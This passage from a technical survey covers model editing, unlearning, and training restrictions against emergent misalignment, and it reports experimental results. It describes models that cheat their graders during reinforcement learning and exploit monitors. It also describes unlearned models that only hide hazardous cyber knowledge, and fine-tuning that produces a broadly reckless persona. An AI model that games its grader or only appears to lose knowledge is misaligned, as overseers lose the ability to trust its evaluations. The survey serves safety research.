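An example with two neurons shows how much this helps. Suppose the sample contains 100 keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), so $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The editor wants to raise one output number by 1 for the key (1, 1). The smallest change to the weights is (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the output by 0.5 for every key in the sample. ROME's change is about (0.01, 0.99), which raises the output for the 100 common keys by only 0.01 and reduces the total squared disturbance from 25.25 to 0.99. But it raises the output for the rare key by 0.99, almost as much as for the edited key. $C$ protects facts according to how heavily ordinary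 text uses their directions, so an edit can disturb a rare fact almost as much as its target, even if the rare fact is important.

For a harder test than earlier ones, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other physicists, they counted how often the true answer still came out ahead. These are the percentages for 7,500 test cases in GPT-2 XL:

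| Method | New answer preferred | Same, in other words | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects or taught the model little more than one phrasing of it. ROME avoided both problems, though the score on neighbouring facts fell by 2.7 points. In one example, the unedited model called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer. After capped fine-tuning on the statement about Curie, the model called Millikan a biologist, whereas ROME left its answer about his field unchanged.

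Testing ROME on neighbouring subjects doesn't show how an edit affects other questions about the same subject. The edited layer computes the key at the end of the subject's name, usually before the model has read what the question is about. It therefore outputs the new value for every question that starts with the Space Needle, including questions about its height or architect, and the penalty protects only one kind of sentence about it. The edit also works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as the iconic landmark in Seattle. Correcting that takes a second edit.

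### Keeping edits out of the way of other facts

Small disturbances add up when a developer makes hundreds of edits to the same model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule them out altogether. Their method, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, allows an edit to use only those directions that the keys of preserved facts do not use. If $K_0$ holds those keys, the method finds a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$. Any change $\Delta$ to the weights then becomes $\Delta P$, and

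$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the layer's outputs for the preserved facts stay exactly as they were. The method chooses the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 .$$

The first term fits the new facts, with keys $K_1$ and values $V_1$. The second keeps the change small, and the third preserves the facts stored by earlier edits, whose keys are $K_p$. In the two-neuron example, an editor who wants to preserve only the common keys can change only the second weight. The exact edit, (0, 1), has no effect on those keys. If the editor wants to preserve the rare key too, $P$ is zero and no edit is possible, for the same reason that three concepts in two dimensions left no harmless update.

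Large models have more room for such edits, but it isn't clear that they have enough. Fang and colleagues represent the knowledge to be preserved with 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. A key in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 14,336 entries, and 100,000 varied keys would normally use all of those dimensions to some extent. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. This cutoff makes the guarantee approximate, and even an exact guarantee would not cover facts whose keys lie outside the sample's directions.

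The results after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 show both the benefit and the limit of editing a located concept. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, in other words | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
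| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would score about 50. ROME and MEMIT scored close to 50 on neighbouring facts, which the edits were not meant to change. AlphaEdit did much better, but its edits still lowered the score on those facts by 21.6 points.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated these experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) and got nearly the same figures, with 69.0% of neighbouring facts kept. A separate score for how well longer texts fit the new fact was far lower than in the original paper, and they could not find out why. On newer models the gains were uneven. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters kept 60.0% of neighbouring facts, down from 85.1%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the method relies on architectural details that some newer models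 lack. If the editor takes the key from the wrong token or layer, the projection protects the wrong directions.

They also made many more edits than the 3,000 that Fang and colleagues had tried. Performance held up to about 3,000 edits and degraded after around 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened general reading and common-sense skills and changed the model's refusals, even though the edits concerned only facts. Location-based edits can therefore affect unrelated behavior, as harmless fine-tuning can, although the effects appear more slowly.

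### Does the location matter?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of nine layers.

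They found almost no relationship between tracing effect and edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits within those layers still changed them.

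Tracing added little even when the choice of layer left much of the variance unexplained. Hase and colleagues used four editing methods on variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. In the original task, tracing may have had little left to explain, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, and most of the variance probably came from that layer's failure. Scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts led to the same conclusion, so a developer who chose the layer by tracing each fact could not expect fewer side effects on neighbouring facts.

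Their explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. On this view, tracing correctly finds where the information is but does not show the best place to change an answer. Tracing still helped on a coarser scale by pointing to the feed-forward parts and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Some editing work now skips the per-model search. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing to moral judgements, uses ROME at a software library's default layer without tracing.

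Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept this criticism of causal tracing but reject the wider conclusion that locating facts is useless. They argue that tracing measures each part's effect on the final output, so it tends to pick out the parts that turn a fact into an answer rather than the parts that look it up. An edit to the answering stage leaves the old fact in the activations, where a question in another form may still retrieve it. To find the lookup stage for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer's activations and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

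They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen parts. They trained the same number of weights whether they chose those parts by the lookup method, by causal tracing or at random. The results differed when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, where models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read almost every athlete's original sport from the early layers. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. On the other half, models edited using causal tracing regained up to 63% of their lost accuracy, while those edited at the lookup stage regained about 20%.

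The evidence for this reply is narrower than the contrast suggests. The relearning result comes from one task; in the others, either every method's edits were easy to reverse or none were. When the researchers edited facts about every athlete in a sport, most choices of location did about equally well. They found the lookup stage by manual analysis, once for a whole class of facts, and it consists of entire feed-forward layers with thousands of neurons each. Training only those layers could not by itself protect the other facts, and in every condition the training loss rewarded the model for keeping them. Control runs on randomly chosen feed-forward parts did worse, though, so the lookup layers do seem to have been a better place to train.

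The two groups also tested edits differently. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the model adopted the new answer, which edits at almost any layer can achieve. Guo and colleagues measured whether the change survived new kinds of question and further training, and found that this depended on where the edit was made. Editing at the lookup stage reduced side effects only slightly compared with editing elsewhere, as measured by errors on neighbouring CounterFact facts.

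Editing units smaller than whole layers may help more. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the vectors of feed-forward layers into readable features, picks out those that belong to a concept and removes them from the weights. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this cut accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7% and improved specificity, meaning how well the edit spares other knowledge, by up to 31% over leading methods. It erased the concept only modestly better than those methods, but the improvement in specificity is the most direct evidence so far that a readable map of features can reduce an edit's side effects.

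### Consequences that an edit should have

Editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it, and these changes are not side effects. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, its visitors pay in euros, and it is no longer a Seattle landmark. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and built a set of tests for them called RippleEdits. They found that prominent editing methods often fail to make the related changes consistently. The tests cover only single edits and a small fraction of each edit's consequences.

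A method that kept every other answer fixed would leave the model contradicting itself, so the editor has to know which other facts should change with the edit and which should stay the same. A projection like AlphaEdit's cannot make that distinction, because it works with the directions of keys and has no information about which facts imply others. If a list of Seattle's landmarks is among the preserved facts, the projection will preserve the outdated list.

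How far an edit spreads to other facts seems to depend on how much they overlap with the edited fact inside the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between facts in the model's activations are the main source of ripple effects, both wanted and unwanted. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates an edit's success on a connected fact to the similarity between the two facts' gradients, which agrees with the first-order formula for a training step. But two facts can have similar gradients because they share a name or a subject, and one fact can follow from another even when they overlap little inside the model. Ripple effects were still an open problem in 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proposed optimising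 an edited fact together with its neighbours.

### Laboratory scores and real answers

Edit scores may also overstate how well the model has learned the edited fact itself. In the usual test, the examiner feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks whether it predicts each next token. If the new answer is "New York City" and the model starts with "Boston", the examiner still supplies "New York" and gives the model credit for adding "City". In real use, the model has to write the whole answer itself, so a wrong first word makes the rest wrong too.

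Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the two kinds of test on single edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, each made on a fresh copy. QAEdit is a dataset they built from ordinary question-answering tests, and zsRE is an older one. MEND uses a second network that has learned to predict suitable weight changes. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded on the edited question, first under the usual scoring and then under the realistic one:

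| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 86.7 | 100.0 → 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |

On QAEdit, more than four in ten ROME edits failed in realistic use, even though no earlier edits had damaged the model. On rephrased QAEdit questions, ROME's success rate fell from 74.4% to 41.1%. Success fell least on CounterFact, probably because many of its answers are only a word or two long. The fine-tuning baseline slightly outperformed ROME on two of the three datasets, so ROME's rule for placing the new value did not make edits more reliable overall. The table measures only whether the model gives the new answer, so it does not test the main advantage claimed for ROME, which is that it leaves neighbouring facts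 unchanged.

### Unlearning

Developers also want to remove some knowledge from models, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In unlearning, they train a model to lose this knowledge while keeping its other abilities. They usually judge the result with a multiple-choice test on the subject. If the score falls to the level of random guessing, about 25% with four options, the method appears to have worked.

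Shone and Dunlap's neuron comparison suggests that most such methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They applied it to publicly released models made with a range of methods for unlearning material related to WMDP-cyber, a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

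That count may slightly overstate what the models retain, since a model that doesn't know the specific fact can sometimes rank the right answer first because the others look implausible. But guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, and the comparison of neurons also suggests that the models retain knowledge of the subject. Shone and Dunlap describe the mechanism behind the unlearning that generalised as similar to a backdoor. That would mean the training added a response to text about the subject and left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

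The wrapper experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest a reason: blocking the unwanted answers may take a smaller change than removing the mechanism that produces them. Removal is also harder to limit to one fact. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons that represent related concepts, so a developer who weakened all the neurons behind one hazardous fact would probably damage harmless knowledge of computing too. Methods that hide the hazardous knowledge may avoid some of this damage, so a good score on harmless subjects is not evidence that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

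## Restricting what training may change

Editing and unlearning are meant to repair a model after training. A developer could instead restrict the training itself to prevent the side effect from forming. One way is to remove a direction from either the activations or the gradient during training. Another is to let chosen examples update only chosen weights, which doesn't require finding a direction.

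### Finding a persona before fine-tuning

For prevention, a developer needs the direction before the side effect exists. Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in the study that compared the inference and accumulation explanations of emergent misalignment. The search used only the original model:

1. The model answered 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral instruction.
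2. It then read each answer twice, once after an instruction that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the writer as carefully cautious.
3. Nadaf averaged the residual stream over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracted the cautious average from the reckless one. The answer was identical both times, so the difference reflects what the instruction had told the model about the writer.
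4. For each subject, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of these differences.

The four directions span a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the directions for two subjects, the overlap of their subspaces is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_a^{\top} U_b \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.51 between subjects, against 0.0008 for random subspaces, so the model represents a reckless writer in a similar way whether the text is about medicine or code. Directions for writing style overlapped even more between subjects (0.80). But only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so Nadaf had not simply found style again.

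Nadaf already knew that narrow bad data can make a model broadly harmful, and so could contrast reckless writers with cautious ones. A developer facing an unknown side effect would not know which contrast to try.

Nadaf also tested how well the first-step calculation forecasts the effect of a whole training run. Adam's first step points along $u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$, where $L$ is the loss on the training examples. Let $M_i$ be the log-probability of a misaligned answer to prompt $i$ minus that of an aligned answer. The forecast for that prompt is

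$$R_i = \nabla M_i \cdot u .$$

Across 75 groups of prompts, this forecast had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual change in $M_i$ after training on insecure code, and the correlation was as strong after 20 steps as after 375. The calculation is therefore a good guide to which prompts will shift. It is a poor guide to which data are dangerous, because the forecast for one version of the code predicted the changes from the other version nearly as well, and harmless chat data scored higher than insecure code. The calculation does not use the persona subspace, so its success is not evidence that readable features improve forecasts.

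### Removing the persona from the activations

For the training experiments, Nadaf extracted the persona directions separately at three of the model's 48 layers. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions at one layer, every forward pass during training replaces the residual-stream vector $h$ with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h .$$

For example, removing the single direction (0.6, 0.8) changes activations of (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6), which have a component of 0 along that direction. The gradient passes through the same operation, so training receives no signal to strengthen the persona at those layers. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

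The training data was risky financial advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with each removal next to the same model or training set-up without it:

| What Nadaf removed | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona directions, from activations during training | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Random directions, from activations during training | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| Persona directions, from the gradient during training | 26.7 | 26.6 |
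| Persona directions, from activations of a finished model | 27.9 | 17.7 |

When Nadaf removed the persona from the activations throughout training, none of the 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned. After a second pass through the data, 0.02% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the removal. The method also worked when the training data was bad sports advice. Removing the persona from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the original model's activations, which made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned while the text stayed coherent. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

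The random control during training can't distinguish this persona's directions from other directions the model relies on heavily. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry about 0.08% of the activations' squared length, and the model uses the persona directions far more than that. Nadaf acknowledges that there is no control using directions the model relies on equally.

### Why removal from the gradient did nothing

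The removal from the gradient forbade the weight updates to write along the persona directions, and misalignment formed anyway. A short derivation shows how training can get round such a filter. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives activations $h$ and adds $Wh$ to the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, and its changes to earlier layers alter the incoming activations by $\Delta h$. The output then changes by

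$$(W+\Delta W)(h+\Delta h) - Wh = \Delta W\,(h+\Delta h) + W\,\Delta h .$$

The filter keeps the persona directions out of $\Delta W$, and so out of the first term. It doesn't affect the second term, in which the original weights act on new activations. The original model already has weights that write the persona into the residual stream, so training only has to trigger them more often. Removing the persona directions from the activations removes the persona from the whole sum.

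Other measurements fit this account. In finished misaligned models, the persona directions made up only about 0.3% of the total weight change. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along these directions, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, so updates along them can cause some of the misalignment. The comparison between removing the directions from activations and removing them from gradients is imperfect, because the activation experiments trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the gradient experiments only two.

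A better choice of weight directions helped slightly. Nadaf found eight output directions shared by the weight updates of three misaligned models, and prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing along them. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction also made the model much worse at portraying a harmful author on request. To find the directions, a developer would first have to train misaligned models.

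Three attempts to edit the persona out of the weights after training also failed. In the most informative one, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then injected the persona at increasing strength. The misaligned preferences came back at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. However, all three edits relied on the same set of directions, and Nadaf judged them by log-probabilities without generating answers, so an edit using a better set of directions might still work.

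### The cost to the trained skill

Nadaf required in advance that the model keep its trained behaviour to within five percentage points, but that behaviour fell from 90.2% to zero when the persona was removed from the activations.

The figure is hard to interpret because Nadaf scored the trained behaviour, reckless financial advice, on the same alignment scale as the side effect. A model that gives sound advice on every subject necessarily scores zero on that behaviour. Reckless financial advice was also an odd skill to preserve, since giving it is part of being reckless. A model fine-tuned on a harmless task could still do the task under the same restriction, but Nadaf measured that on the alignment scale too. The study does not show whether the removal took away a harmful disposition or the ability to represent a bad character. Nadaf also worked alone and tested only one model, trained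 only with LoRA.

Drake and Eberstadt partly replicated this result with a skill that is easier to separate from the persona. While training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, they removed a single persona direction from the late layers on every forward pass. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, against 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and two further training runs gave similar results. The narrow skill largely survived relative to the random control, with 8.0% of the model's code insecure compared with 10.4%. But in another experiment in the same paper, about 28% of the code was insecure after ordinary LoRA training. If those figures are comparable, removing even a random direction eliminated much of the skill. Drake and Eberstadt also took their direction from models that were already misaligned, whereas Nadaf's came from the original model.

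Features that people can interpret may help to limit this drawback. Nadaf's review of related work describes concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method from Casademunt and colleagues, which finds candidate directions by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. People then interpret these directions and choose which to remove during a new training run. Removing the leading directions without this selection also prevented misalignment, but it destroyed the model's performance on the intended task.

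### When the optimiser compensates

Steering away from a persona during training can have the opposite effect to removing it. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed multiple of the persona direction from the activations during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rate of misaligned answers over three runs rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. (Nadaf quotes 51%, the figure from the first run.) With the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Subtracting a random direction did not raise the rate in any run at either size.

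Their explanation is that training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when the persona has an activation of 2, and the developer subtracts 4 throughout training. The weights then have to produce 6 to get the same result, and the activation stays at 6 when the subtraction stops. Projection doesn't encourage this compensation, because the activation is zero whatever the weights produce. The same logic explains preventative steering (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025), which adds the unwanted direction during training so that training pushes the weights less toward producing it.

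Drake and Eberstadt think the danger depends on the data. They argue that a persona helps a model learn to write insecure code but isn't necessary for it, whereas learning to give openly harmful advice partly consists of learning the persona. Working against the persona would therefore backfire only in the second case. Nadaf thinks the danger depends on the operation used. The evidence favours Nadaf, because projection prevented misalignment from openly harmful advice about finance and sports. However, Nadaf also cites as support a fall from 21.4% to 9.8% on bad medical advice, mistakenly attributing it to projection during training. Drake and Eberstadt obtained that result by removing the direction from a model they had already trained. Neither study tried projection during full fine-tuning, which would test the disagreement directly.

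Penalties are a softer restriction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, first fine-tunes a model normally until it is misaligned. It then looks for the responsible latents with a search like OpenAI's, and keeps those that can both cause and repair the misalignment. It then repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, with an extra loss term that penalises movement of the chosen latents in the harmful direction. According to Nadaf, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data, through features or layers that the penalty did not cover. A penalty on a single trait direction failed for a similar reason. So a correct list of harmful features may not be enough, because training can produce the same behaviour through other features.

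### Confining data to chosen weights

These methods all have to find a concept after the model has already learned its own way of representing it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models are not organised so that a capability can be removed cleanly, and that a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods. Gradient routing avoids the search by controlling where in the model a capability is stored during training.

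Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. A developer chooses a mask $m$ for each kind of training data, with a 1 for every activation that may pass a gradient back and a 0 for every one that may not. At a masked layer, the activations $a$ become

$$x = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{stop}$ keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The model computes exactly what it would have computed without the mask. Only the learning changes, because the gradient reaches earlier weights through the permitted activations alone.

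Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to this entry made the model write about California. The entry was also linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted the gradient for those words. They call the wider effect absorption. Once the chosen part of the network represents a concept, training on related data tends to use and develop that part too.

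Absorption matters because labels are rarely complete. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added new neurons, directed learning from those stories towards them, and deleted them after training. Brief further training then repaired incidental damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed the knowledge better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, because a model trained without them still learns from the unlabelled ones. The added neurons provide separate space for the knowledge, as the third dimension does in the three-concept example.

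The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that, in a model with 700 million parameters, the same approach raised the loss by 0.182 on virology text and by 0.032 on general text. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 17% on virology text and 3% on general text. The post adds that the added part must be large enough, or the model will store some of the knowledge in its other weights.

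In the neuron formula from the first section, masking the gradient of a neuron's activation protects its input weights $w_j$ but not its output weights $v_j$, which can still learn from the data the developer wants to confine. A later version, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), therefore masks the gradients of the weights themselves. It also sets the removable weights to zero whenever the model trains on ordinary data, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Another, *Memorization Sinks* (2025), uses gradient masks to confine memorised text to neurons set aside for it.

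*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, each for a different category of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic explains that filtering the training data gives a developer one model with fixed capabilities, whereas modules can stay on for trusted users and be switched off for everyone else. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, according to the forum version of the post. The research is preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

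All these methods shape a model during its main training, so they can't help a developer who starts with a finished one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge within a trained mixture-of-experts model. Hazardous text updates only a set of target experts, and general text updates only the original experts, with the target experts unavailable. The routers learn from both kinds of text, and all other weights stay frozen. The paper argues that hazardous knowledge in the original experts then decays because training no longer reinforces it. Disuse alone may not remove the knowledge, since Masip and colleagues found in their toy model that a feature doesn't change if new data never activates it, unless weight decay shrinks it. Any test of this method should therefore check how quickly the knowledge returns with further training.

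*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closest to the problem of side effects. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to cheat its grader. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds two sets of trainable weights, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. When a monitor detects cheating in an answer, that answer updates only the forget adapter, which the developer removes before deployment. Other answers update both adapters.

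The monitor will miss some cheating, but absorption can help. If the forget adapter has already made undetected cheating likely in the combined model, those answers cause only small updates to the retain adapter. Well-learned examples have little effect in Ren and Sutherland's formula for the same reason. The method can still fail to remove the cheating, and it can also remove useful skills, because honest answers train the forget adapter too. The paper presents the choice between this method and the more usual approach of penalising detected cheating as a trade-off, since penalties may teach the task better but can also produce a model that exploits the monitor.

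Gradient routing sorts by training example, which limits its use against side effects. It can separate virology from cooking, or detected cheating from honest work, but every example in the insecure-code data teaches both the coding habit and whatever causes the broad misalignment. Likewise, each reply in the warm conversations from Ibrahim and colleagues carried both the wanted warmth and the unwanted tendency to agree. If a developer routed all of these examples to removable weights, deleting those weights would remove the wanted behaviour as well.

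### Remedies that need no knowledge of internals

A developer can also change the prompts, the data or the length of training without looking inside the model. In inoculation prompting, for example, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. The request might tell the model that it is a malicious assistant. If the inference explanation is right, this method works for the same reason as the security-course control.

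Drake and Eberstadt's relabelling of the code as a security exercise left no misaligned answers in the same LoRA set-up where removing the persona direction left 1.6%. It weakened the skill by a similar amount, with insecure code falling from about 28% to about 10% of the model's code. Relabelling, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, therefore worked better in the only comparison that used the same model, data and training method. Drake and Eberstadt used internal measurements to study why it worked, and found that relabelling almost stopped the activations from moving towards the persona.

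Inoculation hides the behaviour more than it prevents the model from learning it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that inoculated models rarely misbehaved by default but did so readily when told that they were evil. Even telling a model only that it writes insecure code brought back some of the misalignment. Nadaf cites a separate study in which the technique made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can weaken the protection further.

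Mixing ordinary data into the training set is simpler still. Nadaf says Casademunt and colleagues reported that adding 100 harmless examples achieved the same result as their concept ablation. Concept ablation is therefore useful mainly when a developer cannot change the data. OpenAI found that a little harmless training can also reverse misalignment afterwards. But adding ordinary data is not always safe. In the German experiment, clean number lists activated a habit that the poisoned lists alone had not produced.

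A developer who doesn't know what might go wrong could penalise all drift from the original model by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. Drake and Eberstadt tried this during full fine-tuning on insecure code. The strongest penalty cut insecure coding from 9.9% to zero, erasing the skill the training was meant to teach. They could not tell whether the penalty prevents emergent misalignment, because full fine-tuning on this data had caused almost none. Misaligned answers rose from one to nine out of 800, which they treat as background noise in a single run.

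This penalty is the same for all weight changes of a given size, whatever their effect on the model's behaviour. A small change that triggers an existing persona may therefore be penalised less than a larger one that builds a separate skill. Penalising changes in the model's outputs may work better. The penalty on lost leads that Chen, Zhu and Wang tested preserved more general accuracy than ordinary training.

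Stopping early may preserve more of the skill. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe version had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and 75% in the worst case. They report similar patterns with medical data. But to choose the stopping point, a developer has to test for the particular side effect throughout training. A clean test also doesn't guarantee that the problem is absent. Nadaf notes that in their results, early stopping eliminated the misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.
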